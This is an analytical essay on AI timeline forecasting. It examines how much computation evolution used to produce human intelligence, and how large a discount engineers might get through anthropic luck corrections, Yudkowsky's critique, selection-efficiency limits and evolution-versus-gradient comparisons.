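Shulman and Bostrom applied two rules for reasoning about one's own existence to this question. In a summary of their analysis, Mark Xu compares two possibilities, that intelligence evolves on one in ten planets with life or on one in 10^1000. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were a random sample from all observers who actually exist. In a large enough universe, both possibilities produce some observers, and all of them find that intelligence evolved on their planet. Human existence then gives no reason to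 prefer either possibility, and the surcharge could be huge.

Under the self-indication assumption, people should reason as if they were a random sample from all possible observers. This favours possibilities with more observers, and so strongly favours intelligence being easy to evolve. But a civilisation with powerful computers could simulate vast numbers of observers, so even a few civilisations could fill the universe with them. In that case, the assumption would hardly favour intelligence evolving in every solar system over it evolving a few times per galaxy. A galaxy like ours has about 10^11 stars, so the Earth could have been quite lucky even under this more optimistic rule.

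Evidence from other animals helps under either rule. If a trait evolved several times independently, it can't have been extremely improbable. Octopuses show memory and tool use, yet their last common ancestor with humans lived about 560 million years ago and had a very primitive nervous system. Crows separated from the human line about 300 million years ago and elephants about 100 million years ago. But all these animals inherited neurons, which seem to have evolved only once, so the evidence doesn't show that neurons were easy to evolve. It also doesn't show that an octopus's kind of intelligence could develop into a human's.

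The timing of evolution provides a further clue. Xu gives the example of someone who must pick two locks. The first takes anywhere from 0 to 20 seconds and the second anywhere from 0 to 1,000, with every time in each range equally likely. Among people who open each lock in under 20 seconds, the second takes just as long on average as the first, so their times don't show that it was harder. Similarly, evolution may have had to pass several "hard steps", each likely to take much longer than the Earth will remain habitable. If so, on planets where it succeeded, those steps will appear at roughly equal intervals, and the time left before the planet becomes uninhabitable should be about as long as one interval.

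The Earth is about five billion years old and will remain habitable for perhaps another billion, which suggests around five hard steps. Changes that happened much faster are unlikely to have been hard steps. Humans and chimpanzees separated only about six million years ago, so the enlargement of the human brain probably didn't include one. We can't tell from this argument how hard the earlier steps were, because a step that normally takes 100 billion years would look the same as one that normally takes a billion.

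### From planets to orders of magnitude

*Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* quantifies luck using the economist Robin Hanson's "grabby aliens" model, which estimates how far apart expanding civilisations arise. Erdil infers from it that there is about one such civilisation for every 10^20 planets. The simplest correction would multiply Cotra's total by 10^20, giving 10^61 FLOP.

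That is far too much, because independent planets can't build on each other's progress. If evolution has to pass ten hard steps, each with a 1 percent chance of happening in the time available, the chance of passing all ten is one in 10^20. But a single planet with 100 times as long would have a good chance of passing each step in turn, because evolution there would keep its earlier progress. John Schulman, an AI researcher, argued more generally in the discussion of Erdil's question that running many separate searches and selecting the winner is much less useful than running one search for longer.

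Erdil expressed this as a formula. With N hard steps, the chance of passing them all in a short time T is proportional to T^N. Raising the chance from one in 10^20 to roughly even therefore takes about 10^(20/N) times as long:

surcharge for luck ≈ 20/N orders of magnitude

The surcharge is 20 with one hard step, 10 with two, and 2 with ten, the number Erdil used. Ahuja and Schmidt report Hanson's estimate as about six steps, with a plausible range of 3 to 12. Six steps would mean a surcharge of 3.3, and the range would mean surcharges from 1.7 to 6.7. Ahuja and Schmidt themselves summarize Erdil's correction as "up to 6" orders of magnitude.

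Engineers might not need one long run. They could save the simulation whenever it passed a hard step and start many parallel copies from that point, which is impossible with real planets. That would keep the advantage of a longer search, provided they could recognise a hard step when it happened.

The correction could also be zero. Ahuja and Schmidt report Erdil's argument that the abilities relevant to general intelligence developed within the last ten million years, while hard steps in Hanson's model should be about 300 million years apart. If so, no hard step falls in the relevant period. But Cotra's total starts with the first neurons, about 600 million years ago, so one or two hard steps could fall within the period she counts. Engineers who started from the same point would have to repeat those steps, but could skip any earlier ones, such as the origin of life. The correction is therefore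 roughly the full 20/N if at least one hard step falls within the simulated period, and zero otherwise.

The hard-steps model is disputed. *We Might Not Be So Strange* (Ball 2025) describes recent research suggesting that the supposed hard steps may have been less improbable than Brandon Carter, the physicist who proposed the model, believed. That would reduce the upward correction for luck. Some commenters have suggested that evolution on Earth might equally have been unlucky, in which case the average correction would be small. Others replied that the absence of visible aliens makes good luck more likely than bad.

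Surcharges for luck and for the environment add together in orders of magnitude, because a longer search has to run the environment for longer. With a graphics card for every nematode and ten hard steps, the surcharge is 7 + 2 = 9 orders of magnitude, and a discount of six orders still leaves a requirement of 10^44 FLOP. With Kokotajlo's shared environment and no hard step since the first neurons, the surcharge is only 0.15 orders, and the same discount leaves about 10^35 FLOP. The surcharge can exceed the discounts that forecasters usually propose, but mainly if we assume that every worm needs its own detailed world, or that there were very few hard steps and engineers would have to repeat at least one.

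### Brain designs nobody knows how to specify

Lin's third missing item, the range of possible brain designs, is harder to express as an amount to add to the total. A search can find only designs that its programmers have made possible. Brains have more complicated connections than the networks of 2020, can change their structure during life, and update their activity by more complicated rules. Lin argues that we don't know how to define a set of designs that includes something as capable as a brain and is still small enough to search efficiently. If we could define such a set, we could get an upper bound by calculating how long it would take to try everything in it.

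A search over too broad a set needs more computation, but if the set leaves out every design that would work, no amount of computation will help, and no value of s can represent that. A commenter on Lin's review accepted that a search could fail this way even with 10^44 FLOP, but thought a probability of 5 percent was generous. The commenter had the impression that Lin would say about 50 percent and Cotra about 10 percent. This disagreement affects how much weight to give Cotra's "none of these is enough" hypothesis, and raising the evolution total would not change that weight.

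## Yudkowsky's case that no discount can be estimated

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of advanced AI, argues that the discount cannot be estimated. In his view, natural selection and human researchers use computation so differently that there is no fixed ratio between the amounts they need. The ratio changes whenever researchers find a new method, and nobody knows which method will produce the first human-level AI.

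*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* is an imaginary dialogue in which Yudkowsky argues with earlier forecasters and with a character called OpenPhil, who defends Cotra's report. Yudkowsky wrote OpenPhil's lines, so they aren't Open Philanthropy's own. In a scene set around 2006, somebody on the internet has calculated that evolution took 10^43 operations to produce the human brain, and concludes that AI is a long way off. Yudkowsky admits in a footnote that he has forgotten the exact figure and remembers only that it was "10^40-something". Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, used 10^43 for Cotra's anchor when he summarized the argument in 2022, which may have helped the wrong number to spread.

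### Twenty watts

Yudkowsky argues that an estimate of how much computation evolution used shouldn't affect anyone's estimate of how much the first human-level AI will need, because both quantities are so obscure. He compares computation to energy. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, but being able to supply a computer with 20 watts doesn't mean AI is about to arrive, because chips and neurons use energy in such different ways. Yudkowsky thinks evolution and AI also use computation in very different ways, but people know far less about how either turns computation into intelligence than they know about energy, so the problem with the comparison is harder to see.

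The point is easier to see in symbols. Write E for the evolution total and C(m) for the computation that method m needs to produce human-level AI. Then:

d(m) = log10 E − log10 C(m)

Each method has its own discount. If nobody has invented the method yet, C(m) is unknown, and so is d(m). A forecaster who knew C(m) could calculate dates from it directly, without using E. If Yudkowsky is right, Cotra's discount of zero and Kokotajlo's discount of six are guesses about C(m), expressed relative to E, which has no bearing on C(m).

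Holden Karnofsky, then running Open Philanthropy, replied that he would take a forecast based on energy seriously if AI improved steadily as it used more power and was gaining abilities such as vision just as its power use approached the brain's. He thinks computation meets these conditions. This is a good defense of forecasts based on the computation a brain performs, but a weaker defense of those based on evolution's total computation. Nobody has run an evolutionary search anywhere near 10^41 FLOP, so nobody has seen one improve steadily as it approached that size.

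### A shift of ten orders of magnitude

Yudkowsky suggests that people who insist on biological comparisons use two reference points: the computation evolution took to invent brains and the computation needed to run a single brain. He thinks that in 1960, people with an almost unlimited computer might have had no quicker route to AI than a huge evolutionary tournament among programs, at 10^43 operations. Gradient descent has since lowered the requirement by ten orders of magnitude, bringing it closer to that of running a single brain, and he expects new knowledge to lower it further.

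Alexander's paraphrase for Astral Codex Ten uses a range from evolution to a human childhood, instead of to running a brain. This is useful because the computation needed to run a brain is a rate, which can't be compared with evolution's total without specifying how long the brain runs. At Cotra's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s, about 10^9 seconds of growing up take 10^24 FLOP, 17 orders of magnitude below her total for evolution.

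Taken literally, Yudkowsky's suggestion contains a discount of ten orders of magnitude. That would reduce 10^43 to 10^33, which is eight orders of magnitude below Cotra's 10^41. But he doesn't derive the ten, and presumably took it from the rough gap between the 2006 figure and Cotra's estimates for training neural networks, both of which he rejects. He calls the suggestion "nothing but a clever argument" and advises against using the shift to predict a date.

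Yudkowsky is also confident that people who really understood intelligence could match a human mind with fewer operations per second than a brain uses. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, and a fast serial processor can imitate many slow ones running in parallel, though the reverse is not true in general. To illustrate how far progress could go, he imagines a textbook from the future that explains how to build AI on a home computer from 1995. If such a textbook is possible, the discount could eventually exceed 17 orders of magnitude, and nobody can measure how large it could become.

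### What remains of the upper bound

Yudkowsky's argument is strong against a distribution centred on the evolution total, like Cotra's. He says the 2006 figure was predictably too high, and that he could see this without knowing that gradient descent would succeed. Rerunning evolution requires no idea of how to design a mind, and as researchers learn more about that, they should find methods that need less computation. A distribution centred on the evolution total is therefore centred too high, and widening it doesn't correct that.

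Cotra's reason for that centre was that the total omits some of evolution's computation, and Yudkowsky doesn't discuss such omissions.

The OpenPhil character asks whether an estimate that is predictably too high is at least useful as an upper bound. Yudkowsky answers that the proposed architecture may not work at all. He suspected that a GPT-style network scaled to the size of a brain would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. This objection applies to Cotra's neural network hypotheses, since in 2021 nobody had shown that such a network could reach human intelligence. It is weaker against an estimate based on evolution, because evolution did produce human intelligence, and Yudkowsky's own example of the 1960 tournament assumes that a large enough evolutionary search would succeed.

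The character also points out that if the forecast is predictably too late, then it is an upper bound. Yudkowsky concedes "some justice to that". He argues that biological estimates provide very little information about when AI will arrive, and says that, separately, his own view of AI leads him to expect it sooner than Cotra does.

The argument therefore rules out a point estimate of the discount and gives good reason not to centre a distribution on zero. It doesn't refute the weaker claim that the discount is probably not negative, provided the total includes any extra computation needed to account for environments and luck.

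Karnofsky's main reply relies on that weaker claim. He says most of the criticism targets assumptions that Cotra's report doesn't make, because he values the report for bounding the date of transformative AI, not pinpointing it. Cotra had written that once one route to such AI becomes affordable, somebody will plausibly have taken it or a cheaper one. In that case, a new paradigm would make her dates too late but wouldn't make the calculation useless. Karnofsky accepts objections to 10^43 as a median, but finds it hard to see how the figure could be irrelevant when humans can probably use computation "at least as intelligently as evolution did".

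This defence is fair for the evolution anchor but fits the report as a whole less well. Cotra thought her method would tend to give late dates, but after allowing for other sources of delay, she treated the results as rough central estimates. A forecaster who uses evolution only as a bound also can't claim to know the discount, because the bound is equally consistent with savings of 1, 6 or 16 orders of magnitude.

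Readers of Karnofsky's reply argued over whether a bound so far from current technology is informative at all. One commenter noted that programmers often make an algorithm ten times faster by improving it, but that enormous savings usually come from switching to a fundamentally different kind of algorithm. In that case, the computation used by the old algorithm is a poor guide to how much the new one will need. Paul Christiano disagreed, arguing that a very slow solution is often an important sign that a problem can be solved, and that very large savings are routine. He also considered the size of the bound informative. If it were 40 orders of magnitude away instead of 20, the probability of success within any given order of magnitude would be halved, which he thought was a large change. Both could be right, because a slow solution can show that a faster one is likely to exist without showing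 how much faster it will be.

### How far software follows hardware

Cotra's model already allows for better methods through its term for algorithmic progress. Yudkowsky objects that a steady rate can't represent a change of paradigm, and he tests the rate on the past. If the computation needed for a task halves every two to three years, then researchers using the methods of 2006 should have been able to match any AI of 2021 with about 50 times as much computation, and to reach a professional level at Go with 8 to 16 times as much as AlphaGo used. He finds this implausible because in 2006 researchers were only beginning to learn how to train networks with more than a few layers.

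Carl Shulman, co-author of the 2012 paper, replied in the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that computation still deserves the most attention in a forecast. Computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude, while the human labour devoted to AI had grown by only a few. He thought hardware accounted for more of the progress than labour did, especially since some software advances depend on hardware. Researchers with more computing power can run more experiments and use algorithms that work well only at large scale.

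Vanessa Kosoy, another commenter, doubted that this could pass some obvious tests. She asked whether alpha-beta pruning, a standard method for searching through possible moves in a game, could match AlphaGo with any reasonable advantage in computation, or whether a simple 1960s chatbot like ELIZA could compete with GPT-3. She also objected that algorithms will change even if labour is steady, since a constant number of researchers will keep producing new ones.

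Mark Xu suggested that the two positions can be reconciled if each algorithm has a range in which more computation improves it, beyond which the returns fall steeply. New algorithms may be only slightly better than old ones at small scales, but they keep improving at scales where the old ones have stalled. On this view, new algorithms mainly let people benefit from the hardware they already have.

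Some computer chess results that Christiano posted support this account. He compared Fritz, the program that won the 1995 world computer championship, with Stockfish 8, a much later program. Stockfish 8 could have won in 1995 with about a fiftieth of the computation. But Fritz would have needed so much more computation to reach the standard of 2015 that scaling it up was basically impossible. The later software therefore saved 1.7 orders of magnitude of computation at the 1995 level of play and far more at the 2015 level.

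This is some of the best evidence for Yudkowsky's claim that the ratio is unstable, and it comes from one of his critics. A discount measured on simple behaviour could be badly wrong for human intelligence. The same data show that progress at a fixed level can be quite orderly. The computation needed fell fiftyfold over about twenty years, halving roughly every three and a half years, which is a little slower than Cotra assumed for AI.

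Kosoy saw that Xu's account could justify using biology as an upper bound on the computation needed. If researchers quickly find the best available algorithm for whatever computing power they have, they can match biology with the same amount of computation, or with less if biology uses a worse algorithm. Her argument assumes that evolution couldn't find algorithms beyond the reach of human researchers. She also found it suspicious that performance should rise smoothly with computation across very different algorithms.

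If Shulman is right that hardware leads to better software, the discount depends on how much computing power people have. Long before anyone could perform 10^41 FLOP, researchers would have run many smaller experiments and probably found a better method than evolution. Yudkowsky says much the same about genetic algorithms, which would have needed so much computation that researchers were bound to find something better first. He and Shulman disagree about whether anyone can predict the size of the improvement. Charlie Steiner sided with Yudkowsky, commenting that software could change the hardware needed for AI by more than 20 orders of magnitude even if researchers adapt their software to the hardware of the day.

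### Alexander's verdict in 2026

Yudkowsky argues that biological forecasts have failed before. Moravec estimated that the brain performs 10^13 operations a second and that a supercomputer would reach this speed by about 2010. One did in 2008, and human-level AI didn't follow. But commenters who checked Moravec's 1988 book found that he expected human equivalence in about 40 years, or around 2028, so his forecast hasn't failed yet. The forecast also concerned the computation needed to run a brain, so it is weak evidence about evolution.

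In his 2026 post for Astral Codex Ten, Alexander judged that the kind of paradigm shift he took Yudkowsky to be predicting had not occurred. Progress since 2020 had come largely from more computation, and it had been smooth and measurable, as Cotra expected. The closest exception was test-time compute, introduced around 2024, which lets a model use more computation before it answers. Alexander considered this relevant but too small to count.

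But Alexander also thought that Yudkowsky's case for AI before 2050 was "basically on the mark". Yudkowsky had reasoned that either deep learning would succeed quickly or researchers would look for something better and find it. Alexander thinks deep learning has succeeded quickly.

His verdict is a little harsh on Yudkowsky, who had also written that a modest advance within deep learning would upset Cotra's calculation if it reduced the computation needed faster than her assumed halving every two years. The threefold yearly gain that Alexander cites halves it about every seven and a half months. Yudkowsky's suspicion that GPT-style models would soon stop improving has held up less well, although later models also benefited from techniques that GPT-3 lacked.

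None of this measures the discount. Cotra's slow rate of algorithmic progress is a separate term in the model, and it would have made her dates later whether the discount in 2020 was zero or ten. The continued success of deep learning does weaken the claim that methods change too often for any estimate to remain useful, because forecasters have been able to reason about C(m) for roughly the same m for six years. But they have done so from trends in AI, without needing E.

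A successful training run would finally provide a figure for the discount. If somebody trained transformative AI in 2030 with 10^29 FLOP, the discount from Cotra's total of 10^41 FLOP would be at least 12 orders of magnitude for that year's methods, since the run might have used more computation than necessary. Threefold gains each year for ten years would account for nearly five of those orders of magnitude, leaving about seven for the methods of 2020. The result would apply only to deep learning, and a better method discovered in 2031 would have a larger discount.

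## Whether the discount can be calculated from separate inefficiencies

Shulman and Bostrom thought that avoiding natural selection's inefficiencies would save many orders of magnitude, but they found no good basis for saying how many. Nobody had found one eleven years later, when Ahuja and Schmidt's table of criticisms of the evolution anchor listed the effect of inefficient search as "Downwards; not quantified".

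The obvious approach is to put a number on each inefficiency and add them up. Cotra's total splits into four factors:

10^9 generations × 10^21 animals × 10^7 seconds per life × 10^4 FLOP/s = 10^41 FLOP

The lifespan of 10^7 seconds is the one assumed in the comparison with the genome anchor, and the other inputs come from Cotra. The lifespan doesn't affect the total, because shorter lives would mean more generations.

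### Leaving out other animals

Shulman and Bostrom count about 10^25 neurons in all the animals alive at one time, and fewer than 10^18 in the human population before agriculture. Simulating only a human population of that size would take at least seven orders of magnitude fewer neurons.

In Cotra's figures, the same step reduces the computation much less. She estimates that a human brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, so 10^7 people perform 10^22 FLOP/s, which is three orders of magnitude below the 10^25 FLOP/s of all the worms. Counting neurons makes the reduction look larger because it assigns the same amount of computation to an insect's neuron as to a human's, although human neurons have far more synapses.

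Even the saving of three orders of magnitude depends on the assumption, used in the calculation below, that the human line never used more than 10^22 FLOP/s. This has to be assumed because humans existed for only the last small part of the period, and nobody knows how many of our smaller-brained earlier ancestors were alive at a time. Counting only the six million years since the split from chimpanzees would reduce the total to 2 × 10^36 FLOP, a saving of nearly five orders of magnitude, but the engineers would have to start with the equivalent of an ape.

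Leaving out the other animals also assumes that they contributed nothing. Some were food, predators or competitors, and a simulation would need something to replace them. Others may have belonged to lines that could have evolved human intelligence but didn't. If only one in a thousand lines like ours would reach human intelligence, engineers who simulated one line at a time would need about a thousand runs, which would cancel the three-orders-of-magnitude reduction in computation.

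### Smaller populations

Cotra expected that natural populations were far larger than necessary. Suppose the engineers cut the population again, from 10^7 to 10^4. Each generation then takes a thousandth of the computation, but the search may need more generations.

A favourable mutation begins as a single copy in one animal. If its carriers leave 1 + s times as many offspring as others, its chance of spreading through even a large population is only about 2s. When s is 1 percent, chance eliminates about 98 of every 100 such mutations. Barton, an evolutionary biologist, cites this loss as one reason why selection can favour recombination, the shuffling of genes that comes with sex.

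In a population of N animals, 2Nμ new copies of a particular mutation appear in each generation, where μ is the mutation rate and each animal carries two copies of the gene. The average wait for one that will spread is therefore:

wait = 1 / (4 × N × μ × s) generations

Once established, the mutation takes about (2/s) × ln(2N) generations to spread to everyone. The table assumes a mutation rate of 10^−8 and an advantage of 1 percent.

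| Population | Generations spent waiting | Generations spent spreading | Lives used in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^7 | 250 | 3,400 | 3.6 × 10^10 |
| 10^6 | 2,500 | 2,900 | 5.4 × 10^9 |
| 10^5 | 25,000 | 2,400 | 2.7 × 10^9 |
| 10^4 | 250,000 | 2,000 | 2.5 × 10^9 |

Cutting the population a thousandfold reduces the number of lives only about 14-fold. Nearly all of that saving comes from the first two cuts. Below about 10^5, a smaller population just takes longer to produce the same mutation. The saving would be a full thousandfold only if the population already contained the useful variants.

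A population can also be too small for selection to work. When a variant's advantage is well below 1/N, where N is the population size, random changes in its frequency (drift) outweigh selection. A population of 10^7 can make use of an advantage of one in a hundred thousand, but in a population of 10^4 such a variant spreads or disappears almost at random. Slightly harmful mutations accumulate for the same reason. If human intelligence came from many tiny improvements, the smaller population might never reach it.

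A count of living animals overstates how well selection works in nature. When genes rarely recombine, a good variant often disappears because it shares a genome with slightly harmful ones. For bacteria with typical rates of gene exchange, population geneticists predict that a well-mixed population of 10^12 behaves like an ideal one of fewer than 10^7. This could justify a large discount for very large populations, though the figure for bacteria may not hold for worms or apes.

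### Noise, irrelevant traits and shorter tests

Animal breeders have a standard formula for how fast selection changes a trait:

improvement per generation = i × r × σ

Here i measures how strictly the breeder selects, and σ is the genetic spread of the trait in the population. The accuracy of selection, r, is the correlation between the score used to choose parents and the genes the breeder wants. The square of r is the share of the variation in scores that comes from those genes.

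In nature, the score is the number of surviving offspring. Suppose that 1 percent of the variation in that number is genetic, the rest being luck, and that 1 percent of the genetic part concerns intelligence. Genes for intelligence then account for 10^−4 of the variation (r²), so the score's accuracy as a measure of those genes (r) is 0.01. Selection speeds up in proportion to accuracy, so even a perfect test would make it only a hundred times faster. Multiplying a hundredfold gain from removing luck by another from removing irrelevant traits would give ten thousandfold, which is too high. A more realistic test, in which half the variation in scores came from genes for intelligence, would have an accuracy of 0.7 and make selection about seventy times faster.

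The formula treats luck and irrelevant traits the same way. If a clever animal dies of malaria, the effect on selection for intelligence is the same whether the animal was unlucky or had poor resistance. A forecaster who estimates luck and irrelevant traits separately has to avoid counting the same deaths twice.

Now suppose that the engineers also make the test a hundred times shorter. If random errors average out over the length of a test, the shorter test has a hundred times as much variance from noise, and the accuracy falls from 0.7 to 0.1. Selection is then ten times faster than in nature instead of seventy. The shorter test saves two orders of magnitude per life and the better accuracy saves one, so the three improvements together save three orders of magnitude, while estimating each alone and adding the results would give six.

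Choosing brains by shorter tests could also remove the ability the engineers want. A hundredth of Cotra's 32-year human lifetime is about four months, and at that age a brain that learns slowly but eventually reaches a high level may perform worse than one that runs on instinct.

### Adding up the example

| Improvement | Basis | Saving if estimated alone | Saving in combination |
|---|---|---|---|
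| Simulating only the human line | Neuron and brain figures sourced, use for all of history assumed | 7 | 3 |
| Cutting the population from 10^7 to 10^4 | Assumed | 3 | 1 |
| Removing luck from the score | Assumed | 2 | 1, together with the next row |
| Selecting only for intelligence | Assumed | 2 | Included above |
| Making tests 100 times shorter | Assumed | 2 | 2 |
| Total discount | | 16 | 7 |

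The simple sum would leave 10^25 FLOP and the corrected one 10^34 FLOP, a difference of nine orders of magnitude. Four of the nine come from the first row, where the 7 counts neurons and the 3 counts operations. The other five come from how the savings combine. Two arise because a smaller population waits longer for useful mutations, and three because luck, irrelevant traits and shorter tests overlap.

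Some interactions increase the total. A more accurate test makes each useful mutation more valuable, which raises its chance of spreading and lets engineers use a smaller population before genetic drift outweighs selection. The table omits this effect and the possibility of raising the mutation rate.

Other reasonable assumptions give very different answers, so seven is not an estimate of the true discount. If engineers could not reduce the number of animals or shorten the tests, and intelligence already accounted for 1 percent of the variation in offspring, the discount would be about 1. If they could start six million years ago with all the useful variants present, shorten tests 10,000-fold, and improve on a natural accuracy of 0.001, it would be about 13. That range includes most of the published guesses, so we can't use this exercise to choose between them.

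It also makes the forecast depend on guesses. Every row in the table replaces what evolution used with a guess about what might have been enough, as does the smaller environment that Ahuja and Schmidt considered.

### How much selection can learn in a generation

Another way to look for waste is to estimate how much information natural selection can add to a genome. Shulman and Bostrom mention limits that the physicist David MacKay calculated for a simple model, but they don't apply these limits to the discount.

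The intuition behind such limits is that selection provides information only by eliminating candidates. In *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Yudkowsky describes two parents who have 16 children, only two of whom can reproduce. Each halving of the possibilities provides one bit of information, so keeping one child in eight provides three bits. He argued that mammals gain about one bit per generation, but an addendum reports that simulations failed to match the limit.

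MacKay's results show why sex matters here. In his model, a genome is a string of G bits, each either good or bad, and an animal's fitness is the number of good bits. Parents have more offspring than can survive, and selection keeps the fittest.

Without sex, new variation comes only from mutation, and selection can only keep or discard whole genomes. If half the offspring survive, the population gains at most roughly one bit of information per generation, however many animals it contains.

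With sex, each child gets a random mixture of its parents' bits. In a population where half of the G bits are good, the number of good bits varies between animals with a standard deviation of about √G/2. Keeping the better half of the animals raises the average by about 0.8 standard deviations, so the gain per generation is on the order of √G bits. One death can remove many bad bits at once, and the survivors' good bits combine in later generations.

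For example, if two pure-bred lines differ in 20 genes, only about one in a trillion of their grandchildren will inherit the desired version of all 20 from both parents. Breeders can produce such an animal from a far smaller population by selecting the best animals in each generation and crossing them again.

The human genome's 750 megabytes are 6 × 10^9 bits. Over 10^9 generations, the limit without sex would allow selection to add 10^9 bits, a sixth of the genome. The limit with sex is the square root of the genome's size, about 77,000 bits per generation, which would allow about 8 × 10^13 bits in total, roughly 13,000 times as much as the genome can hold. At that speed, selection could fill the whole genome in around 10^5 generations, but evolution took 10,000 times as many.

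Population size hardly enters into these limits, provided drift doesn't take over. In MacKay's model with sex, each bit in a genome of this size carries an advantage of about 2 × 10^−5, so the population has to be much larger than 50,000. A population of 10^6 would do. An ideal search would then need:

10^5 generations × 10^6 animals = 10^11 lives

Cotra's figures imply about 10^30 lives, which the model suggests is 19 orders of magnitude more than necessary. The discount on computation is much smaller, because each life in an ideal search could require more computation. Cotra's average animal is a worm that performs 10^11 FLOP in its life, while a human brain performs about 10^24 FLOP by adulthood. If each of the 10^11 candidates in the ideal search has a human-sized brain and a full upbringing, the search requires 10^11 × 10^24 = 10^35 FLOP, a discount of six orders of magnitude from the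 10^41 FLOP that Cotra's figures imply for evolution.

That is the figure Kokotajlo needed for his rerun of evolution, but the agreement is weak support for it. The model assumes that every good bit helps independently, so the search never gets stuck, and that the population begins with useful variants of every gene. Real genes interact, and many of the genes that build a brain had to arise first. On the other hand, the calculation assumes that engineers must fill an entire genome, most of which may not matter for intelligence, and that every candidate is run through a complete childhood.

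The limit on one part of an animal, such as the brain, is also much lower than the limit on the whole, because most selection acts elsewhere. The information expressed in a single part typically grows by only a small fraction of a bit per generation. Engineers therefore have less to find, though such slow growth might also suggest more waste. At an assumed hundredth of a bit per generation, 10^9 generations would add 10^7 bits, or about 1.25 megabytes. In the ideal search, the number of lives grows in proportion to the number of bits, so finding 10^7 bits would take about 10^32 FLOP, a discount of nearly nine.

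MacKay's model also implies a limit on how far engineers can speed up mutation. A population can tolerate only about one harmful error per genome in each generation without sex, or around √G with sex, before it loses information faster than selection restores it. Programmers could exceed this limit by keeping a protected copy of their best designs, but they would then no longer be repeating what evolution did.

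### A ceiling from human learning

The sum of the separate savings has a natural limit, whatever their individual sizes. By Cotra's figures, a human brain performs 10^24 FLOP while a person grows up (10^15 FLOP/s for 10^9 seconds), which is 17 orders of magnitude below her evolution total. A discount of more than 17 orders of magnitude therefore means that the entire search, including every failed candidate, uses less computation than one human brain does in that time. Since a search has to produce at least one intelligent system, that system would have to learn more efficiently than a person does. If the engineers had to raise a million candidates, each with as much computation as a human brain performs while a person grows up, the discount could be at most 11 orders of magnitude.

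AI systems in 2020 learned far less efficiently than humans, though beating human learning isn't impossible. By Cotra's count, AlphaStar learned StarCraft from 10,000 lifetimes of experience. Evolution may also have given babies built-in expectations about faces, objects and language, and this help isn't included in the 10^24 figure for a human lifetime's computation. Cotra saw two ways in which training could still need only about as much computation as a human lifetime, but thought both unlikely. A model much smaller than a brain might be enough and learn from rapid feedback, or researchers might find a way to train a very large model on vastly less data than existing trends suggested.

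She also had an economic argument against very low requirements. AlphaStar's 10^23 FLOP cost only around a million dollars, and she expected that companies would already have built transformative AI if that much computation were enough. She therefore gave almost no probability to requirements below 10^23 FLOP, and lowered the probability of those between 10^23 and 10^27. Measured against her evolution total, this nearly rules out discounts above 18 orders of magnitude for the methods of 2020, and counts against discounts between 14 and 18. The argument assumes that companies would have known how to use the computation, so it is weaker than a direct test.

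Uncertainty about brains affects the ceiling of 17 less than it seems to. Cotra's figures are about one operation per synapse per second for a worm and between one and ten for a human brain. If synapses actually need a thousand times as much computation, both the evolution total and the human lifetime total rise by three orders of magnitude, and the difference stays the same. Changing only one of them would move the ceiling, but that would require a reason to think worm and human synapses need such different amounts of computation.

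The largest saving that Shulman and Bostrom mention, 25 orders of magnitude, leaves at least 10^24 FLOP only if the evolution total is 10^49 or more. That is near the top of their range, which ends at 10^51.5. For each of their neuron models, the table first uses Cotra's figure for a human lifetime, then recalculates the lifetime with that neuron model for a brain of 10^11 neurons.

| FLOP/s per neuron | Evolution total (FLOP) | Left after a discount of 25 | Ceiling with a lifetime of 10^24 FLOP | Ceiling with the same neuron model for both |
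|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^41.5 | 10^16.5 | 17.5 | 21.5 |
| 1,000 | 10^44.5 | 10^19.5 | 20.5 | 21.5 |
| 1.2 million | 10^47.6 | 10^22.6 | 23.6 | 21.5 |
| 10^10 | 10^51.5 | 10^26.5 | 27.5 | 21.5 |

Even the Hodgkin-Huxley model, at 1.2 million FLOP/s per neuron, uses too little computation to allow a discount of 25. Only models that divide each neuron into many compartments use enough, and only because the evolution total then assumes more computation per neuron than the human lifetime total does.

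If both sides use the same neuron model, the computation per neuron cancels out and the ceiling is 21.5 orders of magnitude in every row. A reduction of 25 orders from better search alone would exceed that ceiling by 3.5 orders anywhere in the 2012 range. The engineers would have to evolve human-level intelligence with as much computation as one person's brain performs in about four days.

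## What experiments comparing evolutionary and gradient search show

Shulman and Hobbhahn both cite gradient descent as a reason to expect a large discount. Researchers have often compared it with evolutionary methods on the same task, and a measured ratio would be better evidence for the discount than adding up guesses about separate inefficiencies. The results range from a fivefold advantage for evolution to a predicted 90,000-fold advantage for gradient descent. Most of that variation depends on whether the task allows an exact gradient.

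### One score for millions of parameters

Backpropagation finds the gradient, which shows which way and how strongly to adjust every parameter in a neural network, in a single calculation. It also takes little computation. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) reports that omitting backpropagation saves about two thirds of the computation in a training step, so a step with it takes about as much computation as running the network three times.

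A fitness evaluation gives one score for the whole network. Most of these experiments use evolution strategies, an evolutionary method that averages over many such scores to estimate which way to change the network's parameters. The program adds random noise to the parameters, scores the altered copy, and repeats this many times with fresh noise. It then moves the parameters towards the changes that scored well and away from those that scored badly.

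Each score mixes the effects of all the changes, so the program needs many copies to separate them. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculate how much noise remains. If a block of D parameters goes through N random changes, and the program tests each change together with its opposite, then:

squared error of the estimate ÷ squared length of the true gradient = (D + 1) / N

The formula assumes that fitness changes linearly over small distances. A single block in Qwen3-8B, a mid-sized language model, can have 4,096 × 4,096 parameters, or about 17 million. Estimating the gradient for that block with an error as small as the gradient itself would take about 17 million random changes, while backpropagation gives the exact gradient for the same data in one pass. A network with ten times as many parameters needs ten times as many random changes for the same accuracy.

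That holds only if all the parameters matter. Salimans and colleagues give the example of duplicating every input to a simple linear model. This doubles the number of parameters but makes the problem no harder, and with smaller noise and smaller steps an evolution strategy makes exactly the same progress as before. The difficulty depends on the problem's "intrinsic dimension", which may be far smaller than the number of parameters.

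### Training a network from scratch

*On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Zhang, Clune and Stanley, 2017) provides the cleanest comparison. Both methods trained a network with 3.27 million parameters to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image dataset, using 50 images per update. With 10,000 altered copies of the network per update, the evolution strategy reached 96.99 percent accuracy after 2,000 updates, compared with 98.69 percent for gradient descent.

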